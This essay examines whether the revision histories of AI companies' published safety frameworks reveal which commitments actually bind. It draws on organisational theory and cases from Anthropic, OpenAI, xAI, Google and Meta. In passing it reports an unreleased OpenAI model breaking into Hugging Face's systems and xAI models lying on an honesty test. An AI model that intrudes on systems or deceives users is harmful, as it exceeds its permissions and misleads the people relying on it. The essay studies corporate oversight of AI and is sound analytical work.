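# Can the text history of AI companies' safety commitments show which ones bind?

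## The documents and the question

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence publish safety documents that describe the tests they will run on a new model, the results that would make them hold it back, the behaviour they want from it and the uses they forbid. Most of these documents are voluntary, and the companies revise them often. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has revised its main safety policy eight times since September 2023.

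Every revision leaves an older text behind, so anyone can compare what a company promises now with what it promised two years ago. But a promise that disappears may have been empty from the start, or the company may have found that it made no sense in practice. A promise that remains for years may be one the company takes seriously, or one it has not yet had to keep. The question is whether we can use the record of revisions to distinguish these cases, and so identify which promises still bind a company when they become hard to keep.

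The unit of comparison is the commitment, a statement in which a company binds itself to a practice at any strength from "must" to "may". Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of twelve companies' safety policies and compared them using roughly this definition. It includes statements like "we may do X", which may not seem binding, because a company can weaken a promise by changing "will" to "may". A reader who counted only strong statements would mistake that change for a deletion.

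### What the companies publish

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for testing its models for severe risks and acting on the results. Most of these risks are catastrophic, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or automating cyberattacks. The company writes the framework and can change it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the document and recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership decides. An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. A company that broke such a promise used to risk only its reputation, but since January 2026 a California law has required large developers to comply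 with the frameworks they publish.

A model specification is a published document stating how a company intends its models to behave, for instance which requests they should refuse and whose instructions take priority. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec and Anthropic calls its version a constitution. The company is free to rewrite this document too. These documents are awkward as promises because keeping them depends on the behavior of a model that the company only partly controls. If a model breaks a rule, the company may have ignored its own rule, or it may have trained the model as well as it knew how and failed.

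Usage policies are rules for customers. Anthropic revises its policy every year. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) summarised the latest changes on 8 October and set them to take effect on 12 November. Anthropic says most of them clarify existing rules. For example, it moved its scattered bans on fake accounts and fabricated news sites into a single section. The penalties in a usage policy fall on customers, who can lose access if they break the rules. The company implicitly promises to enforce those rules, but it faces little penalty if it quietly stops.

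Pledges to governments differ in that no single company can edit them. The most important are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, in which sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. Four more joined later, and there is no penalty for breaking the pledge. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, listed twelve published frameworks at the end of 2025. Six signatories had published nothing similar: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

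The last documents are filings with legal force. In November 2026 Anthropic amended its share prospectus, the document a company files with US regulators before selling stock to the public, to tell investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as having decided this "based on what we expect from future models". The day before, in the technical report on its newest model, Anthropic had said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner thinks both statements can be true, since the report is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the research is going. The statements carry different risks for the company. Investors can sue over a materially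 false statement in a prospectus, and a company that wants to correct one has to file another amendment, which leaves the old wording on the public record.

### The main frameworks and their versions

Most safety frameworks exist because of the Seoul pledge. Its signatories promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Anthropic published the earliest in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit. The other nine came afterwards. Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Magic, a developer of coding models, published theirs in the summer of 2024, and seven companies published in a single fortnight of February 2025. The pledge therefore seems to have got companies to write something down, but the dates don't show whether it changed anything else they did.

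Seven of the twelve companies have published more than one labelled version.

| Company | Framework | First published | Later versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 2.0 (October 2024), 2.1 (March 2025), 2.2 (May 2025), 3.0 (February 2026), 3.1 and 3.2 (April 2026), 3.3 (May 2026), 3.4 (July 2026) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023, as a "beta" | 2 (April 2025) |
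| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 2.0 (February 2025), 3.0 (September 2025), 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | June 2024 | 2.0 (July 2026) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, now Advanced AI Scaling Framework | February 2025, labelled 1.1 | 2 (April 2026) |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | February 2026 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, renamed in December 2025 | February 2025, as a draft | Second draft (February 2025), August 2025, December 2025, June 2026 |

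Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia have one labelled version each. These dates come mostly from Zhu, where the newest framework is from July 2026, so a company with few versions could have published another since.

Anthropic's entry is current. Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December, and the newest version on it is still 3.4, effective 8 July. Not every update to the page changes the policy, because Anthropic also uses it to post other news, such as a new risk report or a change to its whistleblowing rules. OpenAI's entry may soon be out of date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its framework, and the rewrite does not appear to have come out by early December.

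Changes to the texts are unsurprising. OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its framework "a living document" and used the phrase again for version 2 in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. All twelve companies included some provision for updates, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### Inside a clause, and between two versions

Most frameworks center on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" for a model that significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" for one that opens a new route. *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws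 and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

A threshold has no effect until a company attaches a consequence to it, which makes it an if-then commitment. Under OpenAI's version 2, for example, the company does not deploy models that reach the High threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". For models that reach Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release them. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

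In the OpenAI clause, "do not deploy" leaves little room for interpretation, but "sufficiently minimized" leaves a good deal, and OpenAI's leadership judges when the risk is small enough. The company could also change what the clause requires without editing it, by redefining "High" on another page. Definitions like this matter in practice. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that readers could interpret its threshold for automated research as a doubling in either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and it chose the former. Seven months later it was telling investors that it had met a threshold matching that description.

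To follow such changes, a reader needs to know what differs between two versions. A version is the text as it stood under one label or date. Companies vary in how much they help with this. A changelog lists the changes in the company's own words. For version 3.3, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", but did not say in which direction the threshold moved. A redline marks every textual change from the previous version, so the reader can see the old and new wording together. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions. For version 3.0, which it called a comprehensive rewrite, it published an announcement explaining its reasons but no redline. Zhu found no account of any kind for xAI's revisions.

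Redlines mark a corrected date in the same way as a dropped promise. Zhu found fifteen marked passages in the redline for Anthropic's version 3.1. Six were editorial, and the other nine amounted to five material changes, meaning changes to a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. Zhu's silent revision rate measures how many material changes a company leaves out of its own account of what changed.

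### Words that stay and promises that hold

A durable commitment still constrains what the company does when keeping it is against the company's interests. A ceremonial commitment earns approval from outsiders but does not change what the company does. Sociologists call the gap between an organisation's policy and its practice decoupling. Both definitions depend on the company's conduct, not on whether the sentence is still in the document, though it is easy to mistake a deleted clause for a broken promise and a surviving clause for a kept one.

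OpenAI gave a neat demonstration of the difference on 18 August 2026. It had concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, and it said it had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had committed itself in the framework to pausing at that point. On the same day the company said it was rewriting the framework, which in its view, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports, no longer fitted the systems it was building. So the company acted in line with its text while preparing to replace it. (The framework may not have been the only reason for the pause. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.)

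A commitment's wording can stay the same or change, and the company's conduct can match the original wording or depart from it. That gives four combinations, illustrated here with clauses from a fictional company.

| Combination | The clause | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Words stay, conduct matches | "We will not release a model that crosses our biology threshold until an outside laboratory has tested its safeguards." | The sentence survives four revisions. A model crosses the threshold, the laboratory needs ten weeks, and the company waits while a rival launches. |
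| Words stay, conduct departs | "Our board will read the risk assessment before every release." | The sentence survives four revisions. The board receives the assessment nine days after the launch. |
| Words change, conduct matches | "We will give government testers thirty days with each new model." | The company turns "will" into "may". The testers keep getting their thirty days, even before a launch the company is desperate to make. |
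| Words change, conduct departs | "We will stop training if we cannot protect the model from theft." | Security work falls behind. The company deletes the sentence in March and carries on training in April. |

A reader who has only the texts cannot tell that the laboratory clause is durable and the board clause is ceremonial. The same reader will think the testers have been let down, although they have so far lost only the assurance. The theft clause is harder to classify. It was not durable, because it failed as soon as it became expensive to keep. But it may have led the company to spend heavily on security for two years before that, in which case it was not ceremonial either.

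Real cases are even messier because conduct and text affect each other. The first version of Anthropic's policy required it to test its models every three months. Anthropic finished one round three days late, disclosed this itself in October 2024, and in the same revision lengthened the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushing makes tests worse. The edit is equally consistent with a company loosening a rule it had just broken and a company that checks its own compliance to the day.

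### Recovering the old texts

This comparison requires the superseded versions, and the companies hold most of them. Anthropic links to its old policies from its policy page. It also keeps an archive of former goals from its safety roadmap, a companion to the policy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives each goal's earlier wording, target date and outcome. Such archives are useful, but the company decides what stays in them. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of another companion document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, but left the changelog up, so readers can see what Anthropic says it changed but can't check it against the old text.

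The main outside source is the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that saves dated copies of web pages. Zhu started from the companies' own version lists and announcements, then searched the Archive's captures for anything missing, and never assumed that a version existed because the numbering had a gap. Thirty-five files came from the companies and fourteen from the Archive. Zhu also computed a hash for each file, a short string that identifies the file's exact contents and changes if even one character is altered.

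The fingerprints matter because companies sometimes replace a file without changing its label. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most were trivial, such as Google DeepMind correcting the spelling of a contributor's surname, but Meta's was substantive. Meta published version 1.1 of its framework in early February 2025, and by 28 March it had replaced the text but kept the version number. It had deleted a few words from the statement of scope, so the framework now covered only models that exceed the most capable ones available, not those that match them. It had also changed the condition under which it would refuse to release a model. Two people who cite "version 1.1" may therefore be citing different promises. Anyone who compares version 2 with the later version 1.1 file will miss both changes, because that file already contains them.

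## The view that published commitments are mostly ceremony

The most sceptical view of safety policies is that companies publish them because outsiders expect a responsible company to have one. Publishing a policy meets that expectation whether or not anyone at the company follows the policy. Sociologists developed this idea in the 1970s from studies of schools, where official standards had little to do with what teachers did in class.

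### How a rule becomes a ceremony

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) begins with the fact that researchers kept finding organisations whose staff often broke the rules and never carried out the decisions. This conflicted with the standard theory that organisations have departments, plans and written policies because these help to coordinate the work. If the formal structure doesn't run the work, there must be another reason why organisations have so much of it.

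Meyer and Rowan's explanation starts outside the organisation, with shared beliefs that certain structures are the proper way to pursue certain purposes. They call these beliefs myths because people take them for granted without checking, though they may well be true. An organisation that adopts the expected structure looks competent and finds it easier to attract money, staff and official tolerance, while one without it looks negligent. Their example of No Smoking signs is very close to a safety policy. The owner of a building needs the signs to avoid charges of negligence, "regardless of their enforcement". After a failure, managers can also produce economic analyses to show that they were prudent, even if perhaps nobody reads or believes them.

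The structure then interferes with the work, because outside expectations are too general to fit particular tasks and different audiences want incompatible things. An organisation that refused to conform would lose support. Admitting that the structure is for show would destroy its benefit, and promising reform would concede that the present arrangement is inadequate. So organisations usually decouple the two, keeping the structure but doing the work without following it closely. Managers delegate to professionals and avoid checking too carefully. Goals become vague, and data on results disappear. Meyer and Rowan write that hospitals define their job as treating patients rather than curing them, and try to ignore cure rates.

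Meyer and Rowan argue that this kind of ceremony survives because of what they call the logic of confidence. Everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job, and checking would imply that somebody isn't. Accreditors, boards and government agencies go along with this because it is easier to accept credentials at face value than to investigate. Meyer and Rowan insist that the resulting good faith is "in no way fraudulent", since people who believe in the ceremony often work hard behind the scenes to make things come out right. Showing that the people who wrote a safety policy were sincere would therefore not refute the theory.

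The theory applies less where buyers can judge the product. Customers can inspect a car, so carmakers have to keep their rules and their work more or less aligned. An education is much harder to inspect. AI companies seem to be in both positions. Programmers quickly notice if a coding model is bad, but nobody can tell from using a model whether the company properly tested its ability to help someone make biological weapons. We should therefore expect the same company to manage its models' abilities tightly and its safety promises loosely.

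### What this predicts for a safety policy

If Meyer and Rowan are right, companies will adopt safety frameworks when outsiders begin to expect them, and the documents will resemble each other more than the practices do. The timing fits, since seven companies published frameworks in the fortnight around the Paris summit deadline. If they are right, the wording will also be firm about procedures but vague where it might stop a launch, and companies will display their commitment readily while giving inspectors little access.

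This view makes the revision history hard to interpret. A ceremonial clause places no burden on the company, so it should last, and its survival would be no evidence that it binds anyone. It becomes a liability only when somebody starts checking it or a law attaches a penalty, and the view predicts that the company will rewrite it then. A deletion might therefore mean that the clause had just begun to constrain the company.

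### Policy without practice, and practice without purpose

Meyer and Rowan were mainly concerned with organisations that adopt a policy and don't carry it out, which Bromley and Powell (2012) call policy–practice decoupling. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell argued that another gap, means–ends decoupling, had become more common and more consequential. This is when an organisation carries out its policy faithfully but still doesn't achieve the policy's purpose.

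Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a campaigning group that tracks companies' safety policies, describes a case at xAI. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Unless one accepts this defence, xAI did not follow its policy in practice, and the framework gave little reason to expect such an exception.

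xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which came in at 49%. This time practice matched policy. But a model that lies 49% of the time is hardly safer than one that lies 51% of the time, and it isn't obvious that either number says much about whether people could lose control of the model. A company could run this test on every model, publish every score, obey the limit each time and learn very little about the danger.

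Google is a less certain example. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves a model's performance. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini models. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, and later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on that model. If so, the evaluations Google first cited were of a different model.

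Bromley and Powell argue that this second gap is spreading because outsiders now demand more accountability, which has made plain neglect embarrassing. In *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022) review two decades of research and describe a typical path in which an organisation adopts a policy for show, comes under more monitoring, starts to implement the policy in earnest, and still misses the goal.

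*Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) gives an example from a development charity working in Asia. The charity's head office in Britain began counting the people each project helped. Staff in Asia had been good at small, inventive projects suited to particular places, but these produced low counts, so they began copying projects that produced high ones. They built a lot of toilets, but there was hardly any sign that local people became healthier. The director for Asia said, "In the books it's a success story. But for us it's a failure."

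AI evaluations are open to the same problem, because a company can count tests more easily than it can measure safety. Leicht's *Problems in the AI Eval Political Economy* argues that incentives favour the less helpful evaluations, and that evaluations can make inaction seem normal.

Bromley and Powell expect organisations in this position to grow more complicated internally, divert resources from their core goals, and live in a state of "perpetual reform". Anthropic revised its main policy eight times in under three years, which could be perpetual reform or a company learning how to test a technology that keeps changing. Readers can't tell which from the number of revisions.

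### Buybacks that companies announced and did not make

A handful of cases can't show how often commitments are ceremonial. The best large study comes from finance, where researchers can measure both what a company said it would do and what it did. In the late 1980s American investors wanted proof that managers were serving shareholders, and companies responded by announcing share buybacks. A buyback plan is a formal, board-approved policy to buy a stated number of the company's own shares, with no set schedule.

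In *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), Westphal and Zajac followed 412 large American companies from 1985 to 1991. These companies adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years. In an average year, they bought only 9% of the shares available under a plan. On average, they had also left 57% of the shares in their earlier plans unbought.

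Those figures alone don't prove that the plans were for show, since a company might run short of cash or find a better use for it. So Westphal and Zajac asked which companies failed to follow through. They first modelled which companies adopted a plan, to correct for any unusual traits of adopters. They then modelled how much stock the adopters bought back over the following five years, controlling for factors such as cash flow, debt, size and performance. Executives generally prefer to keep control of spare cash, so if the plans were ceremonial, companies should buy back less when the chief executive dominates the board. Their measure of dominance combined the chief executive's length of service relative to the directors', the share of directors appointed after the chief executive, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned.

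Companies with dominant chief executives bought less. So did companies that shared directors with others that had left their plans unfinished, which suggests that directors spread the practice between boards. But the effects are small. In the main model, a chief executive one standard deviation more powerful than average is associated with about 0.4 percentage points less buying a year. If all the companies sharing directors with a firm had bought nothing, the firm would buy about two percentage points less than if they had all bought everything they had planned. Boardroom politics explains some of the gap between announcement and purchase, but probably not most of it.

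Institutional investors were among those pressing for this kind of policy, yet companies in which they held more of the stock carried out less of their plans. Westphal and Zajac suggest that large investors are easier to satisfy with symbols because they find it hard to sell their shares and are keen on the formal signs of good governance.

Companies can also benefit from commitments they don't carry out. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, studied over 400 companies across ten years and found that investors reacted well to long-term incentive plans for executives even when companies never used them. Companies granted no shares under 54% of such plans. Adopting a plan for show also made more serious reforms less likely. I think this is the most worrying result for AI policy, because an ignored safety framework could be worse than none if it persuades legislators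 that the problem is under control.

Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, found that companies that adopted these plans early were more likely to intend to carry them out, while later adopters may have been seeking legitimacy. If safety frameworks follow the same pattern, the companies that published before the Seoul summit should keep their promises more often than those that rushed to meet the Paris deadline.

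A company that announces a buyback plan and buys nothing hasn't strictly broken a promise, because the plan has no deadline. Buybacks are therefore a good guide to clauses worded "we may" or "we intend to", but less so to "we will not release".

### Ethics staff before the safety frameworks

Researchers had used these ideas to study work inside AI companies before the first safety framework appeared in September 2023. They studied teams hired to work on fairness, transparency and similar concerns, so the findings are now dated, but those teams had much the same job of turning published principles into product decisions.

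*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff, and about 40 hours at industry talks and workshops. Coworkers were usually friendly to the ethics staff but often did nothing. Product managers controlled the time and money, and they had products to launch. Companies rewarded staff for hitting numerical targets, and fairness was hard to put into numbers. Frequent reorganisations broke up the personal relationships on which the work depended; one intern had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff who pressed harder risked their careers, and some staff learned to avoid the words "fairness" and "ethics" and to talk about making a better product.

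Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 professionals at eight companies between February and July 2023, when the field was a little more established. The practices had begun to take hold, and some companies had fixed release procedures, required documentation and shared tools for measuring problems. But ethics staff still had no authority over products, and they got changes mainly when they could present an issue as a matter of regulation or product quality. This is close to what Bromley and Powell would predict, since companies had adopted more practices without getting much closer to the goals those practices were meant to serve.

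Both studies rely mostly on the people whose advice companies were ignoring, who may not have seen the good reasons for ignoring it. Neither study supports the claim that commitments are purely ceremonial. Ali and colleagues reject the idea that the teams were mere "ethics washing", because staff did sometimes get products changed. Whether staff succeeded depended on who they knew and how persuasive they were, when it should have depended on the policy.

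### The argument from money

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued more bluntly against safety frameworks, which they called RSPs after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. They wrote, in a line Gallagher quotes, that the policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

Hermle and Leicht's argument rests on funding, not on myths or the logic of confidence. Training the most advanced models costs enormous sums. Investors and technology companies supply the money and computing power because they want a return, and they won't keep funding a developer that might refuse to sell its product. So even a company founded for the sake of safety has to act like any other profit-seeking company, or lose its funding to one that will. Nothing outside the company forces it to keep its policy. Public pressure is a weak substitute, and Hermle and Leicht pointed out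 that Meta then had no such policy and didn't seem to suffer for it. They also feared that the frameworks would reduce the pressure for regulation.

Meyer and Rowan would expect a company to leave an inconvenient clause in the document and work around it, whereas Hermle and Leicht expect the company to delete it. Both can be right if companies work around a clause while nobody is checking and delete it when they can no longer work around it discreetly.

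Events have fit the prediction fairly well. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central promise to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". One would expect decoupling to begin under this kind of pressure, with a company keeping its rule but biasing the judgement that triggers it. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure.

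Still, Hermle and Leicht give no date for their prediction, so any commitment that survives could be one that has not yet become inconvenient enough to drop. And a promise that a company drops after two and a half years may have had considerable effects before then. Their argument gives a strong reason to doubt that a voluntary promise will survive a direct conflict with revenue, but a much weaker reason to think that the promise never did anything.

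### When the audience wants a ceremony, and when the practice has no policy

A ceremony meant for outsiders might also fool an organisation's own staff, as the charity that counted toilets suggests. The director in Britain who had introduced the count told Ramoglou and colleagues that he had never wanted it to guide the work. He wanted a figure to show the public and donors, and he was frustrated that some staff had come to treat it as the most important thing.

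In what they call the institutional game, a policymaker publicly demands a practice while silently expecting everyone to adopt it only for show. Readers can't tell this from a sincere demand by the wording, because an official who calls a measure imperative may believe in it, not care about it, doubt it but intend to enforce it, or hope that sensible people will ignore it.

If the governments at Seoul were playing this game, a company that published a framework and then ignored it gave them what they wanted. The pledge's lack of any penalty fits that reading, but it fits at least as well with governments that wanted real commitments and knew that companies wouldn't sign anything stricter. Ramoglou and colleagues could tell the difference only because they talked to the director. They also limit their argument to accounting and auditing measures and set ethical commitments aside, so applying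 it to catastrophic risks extends it beyond what they claim.

Their case also gives a reason to doubt this view, because the staff in Asia took a ceremony seriously and rebuilt their work around it. A safety policy that executives wrote for show could have the same effect if it reaches engineers who believe it.

Companies may also do more than they write down. In *Decoupling in a Different Way*, Desai (2026) points out that the usual theory assumes outsiders can't see what an organisation does. When they can, a formal policy adds little to the organisation's reputation and makes the practice harder to abandon, so the organisation may prefer to follow the practice without committing to it. Desai tested this on community policing in a national panel of American police agencies. Agencies that did more community policing were more likely to have a formal policy on it, but the link was weaker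 where they faced competing outside pressures and needed flexibility. Desai found no support for the idea that powerful outsiders could push agencies to write policies as the practice spread.

An AI company might similarly give government testers early access to every model but refuse to promise it. A history of its policies would then omit one of its better practices. But model testing is less visible than police work, so AI companies may have fewer such practices than police do, and outsiders will find them harder to confirm.

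### What would count against the theory

The theory now seems able to explain any outcome. A company that ignores its policy is decoupling, and so, in a second sense, is one that follows its policy while the danger remains. Deleting a clause is taken as a sign that the clause was inconvenient, and behaving well without one as a sign that the company is keeping its options open. Scholars of organisations have noticed how broadly the term is now used, and Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) raise this concern in the title of *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*

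In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinationals through 359 interviews and found that companies under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some gaps were intentional, while others emerged from local decisions that nobody had coordinated. A gap between policy and practice therefore doesn't show that anyone planned it.

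I don't think the objection defeats the theory, because the theory makes specific predictions that can fail. Westphal and Zajac could have found that the chief executive's power made no difference to buybacks. Another of their predictions got only weak support, since a history of unfinished buybacks barely predicted the next one on its own. The theory becomes empty only when people use it to explain a single company's behavior without first saying what they expected to see.

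The strongest evidence against the ceremony view should be an AI company keeping a commitment when doing so hurts its business and nobody is watching. Suppose an internal test shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold. No outsider knows about the test, a rival is about to launch, and the company holds its model back for three months because its policy requires it. A company that only wanted approval would have no reason to do this. One such case might be due to an unusually stubborn executive, but several at different companies would be very hard to explain as ceremony. These cases are difficult to find because outsiders don't see them when they happen, though court records and former employees sometimes reveal them later.

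OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 is weaker evidence by this standard than it first appears, because OpenAI announced the pause itself, soon after the Hugging Face break-in, and two weeks is a fairly small sacrifice. The pause shows that the company would give something up to keep its published commitments, but not that it would have done so if no one had been watching.

A second test follows from Meyer and Rowan's point about products that buyers can inspect. If commitments are mostly ceremony, companies should keep the clauses that outsiders can easily check and neglect the ones they can't. If they break both kinds equally often, ceremony is the wrong explanation. xAI's honesty limit fits this prediction poorly. It was a single number on a named test, about as easy to check as a clause can be, and xAI released a model well above it within a week. A company careful about appearances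 would have written something vaguer. Perhaps xAI believed its own argument about coding models, or perhaps it didn't much care what outsiders thought.

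## The view that commitments guide companies even when they are revised

A company can publish a promise for show and still end up keeping it. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to tolerate a gap between policy and practice as long as nobody inspected it closely. Other researchers think the gap is often temporary. In their account, a company announces more than it can deliver, employees and critics take the announcement seriously, and practice gradually moves towards it. If they are right, a policy can shape a company's conduct for years and still be rewritten several times, because the people trying to follow it learn which parts work.

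### Talk that runs ahead of practice

Companies often describe themselves as more responsible than they are. Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen call an organisation's description of itself "aspirational talk" when its practices can't yet live up to it. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), a paper on corporate social responsibility (CSR), they argued that this mismatch isn't necessarily bad and may lead companies to improve.

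The argument comes from the philosophy of language. J. L. Austin pointed out that people do some things, such as apologising or promising, simply by speaking. In *Talk-action Dynamics*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2021) separate the act of speaking from what listeners do about it later. A company that says it will be carbon neutral by 2030 has made a promise by saying so. Whether it cuts any emissions depends partly on how employees, customers and campaigners respond, which the company can't fully control. Even a vague slogan can prompt a response. BP's "Beyond Petroleum" committed the company to nothing definite, but it inspired parodies and increased the pressure on BP to phase out fossil fuels.

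The gap between aspiration and practice therefore closes only if somebody presses the company to close it. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2020), in *Timely Hypocrisy?*, argue that aspirations improve practice when audiences take the goals seriously, tolerate a temporary gap and demand action. They cite research on Shell, whose language about sustainable development drew it into discussions with its critics and eventually led it to change some of its practices. At Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug company, the pressure came from its own managers responsible for corporate social responsibility (CSR), who presented CSR in ways that changed how other managers understood it.

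Christensen and colleagues also give an example where talk achieved much less. Hershey, Mars, Nestlé and Toms have all supported ending child slavery, yet cheap cocoa production in West Africa still depends on child labour. This fits the argument of the organisation theorist Nils Brunsson that talk in one direction tends to compensate for action in the other. For example, a company might set up a council for gender equality, which reassures everyone and lets the company put off acting on it. Christensen and colleagues think Brunsson neglects what talk can do over time, but they accept that the risk is real. Their argument is conceptual and rests on examples, so it doesn't show which outcome is more common.

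*CSR as Aspirational Talk* prompted a long debate, and *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) describes scholars as still divided. The 2020 paper argues that managers' aspirational talk can attract employees' attention and scrutiny, but that employees disengage if the talk continues unchanged. An AI company that keeps repeating a safety promise without acting on it could lose the attention of the employees who would have held it to the promise.

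### How critics got inside the banks

The Equator Principles are voluntary rules for banks that finance large projects such as dams, mines and power stations. In the early 2000s campaigners targeted four banks, including Citigroup, over logging and fossil fuels, and ABN AMRO, over palm oil in Indonesia. The four recruited six more banks and launched the Principles in June 2003. By May 2012 the Principles had 77 adopters. *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, 2012) studied how people talked about the Principles, using 42 interviews and more than 750 public documents from 2003 to 2010.

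At first the Principles looked like a clear example of a ceremonial commitment. One campaigner said that a bank could join just by issuing a press release. Some banks avoided the rules by putting a risky project in a lower risk category, or by restructuring the loan so that it no longer counted as project finance. An interviewee at one member bank had come across another member bank that was surprised to hear it needed to train its project finance staff on environmental issues.

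In the early years the banks mostly emphasised how many banks had joined, while campaigners complained that joining changed very little. From 2007 the banks talked more about implementation and transparency, which is what the campaigners had been asking for. Haack and colleagues call this moral entrapment. A bank that publicly accepts its critics' standard has more or less admitted that it falls short, so doing nothing becomes embarrassing. The result is creeping commitment, in which a bank gradually takes on the obligations it once only professed.

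Campaigners pressed the banks from outside. In 2004 they founded BankTrack, a network that monitored the banks, and they kept raising the same demands at meetings. Inside the banks, the employees who ran the Principles passed these demands on to colleagues, many of whom saw the rules as a cost. One employee who did this called it a mediating role. But a campaigner said that banks would resist a proposal and then come back years later with something "very much watered down".

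Representatives of banks that had refused to join repeatedly said they worried that the Principles "may get out of control". They may just have wanted a respectable excuse, but it would be an odd thing to say about a standard that everyone knew to be empty.

Haack and colleagues argue, as a lesson for people who design standards, that easy entry let the Principles spread, and that once most banks had joined, they found it harder to ignore what they had signed. Tougher rules at the start might have kept the group small. If the same is true of AI, a weak pledge with twenty signatories could eventually do more good than a strict one with three.

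But the study measures the banks' language, and Haack and colleagues say they have no direct evidence of changes in what individual banks did. They also say they can't tell whether the campaigners' criticism caused the language to change. The story about reformers inside the banks appeared only twice in the public documents. It came mostly from interviews, some with people who had reason to see themselves as reformers.

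András Tilcsik's 2010 study of a government agency in a post-communist country, which Haack and colleagues cite, comes closer to showing a change in practice. The agency adopted a formal budgeting policy largely for show, and officials went on allocating money much as before. To keep up appearances, the agency hired people who knew how to run the formal procedure. These new employees believed in the procedure, and as they gained influence, the agency began to follow it.

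A ceremonial rule can start to guide what people do in this way without any change to its wording. Someone comparing successive versions of the agency's policy could have missed the most important thing that happened to it, and would have learned more by finding out whom the agency hired.

### What the old policy did inside Anthropic

Anthropic gives a similar account of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it hoped would force it to treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model. It says the policy did so to some extent. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, which is partly meant to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. To meet that standard, it developed better classifiers, programs that detect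 and block dangerous material in users' requests and the model's answers.

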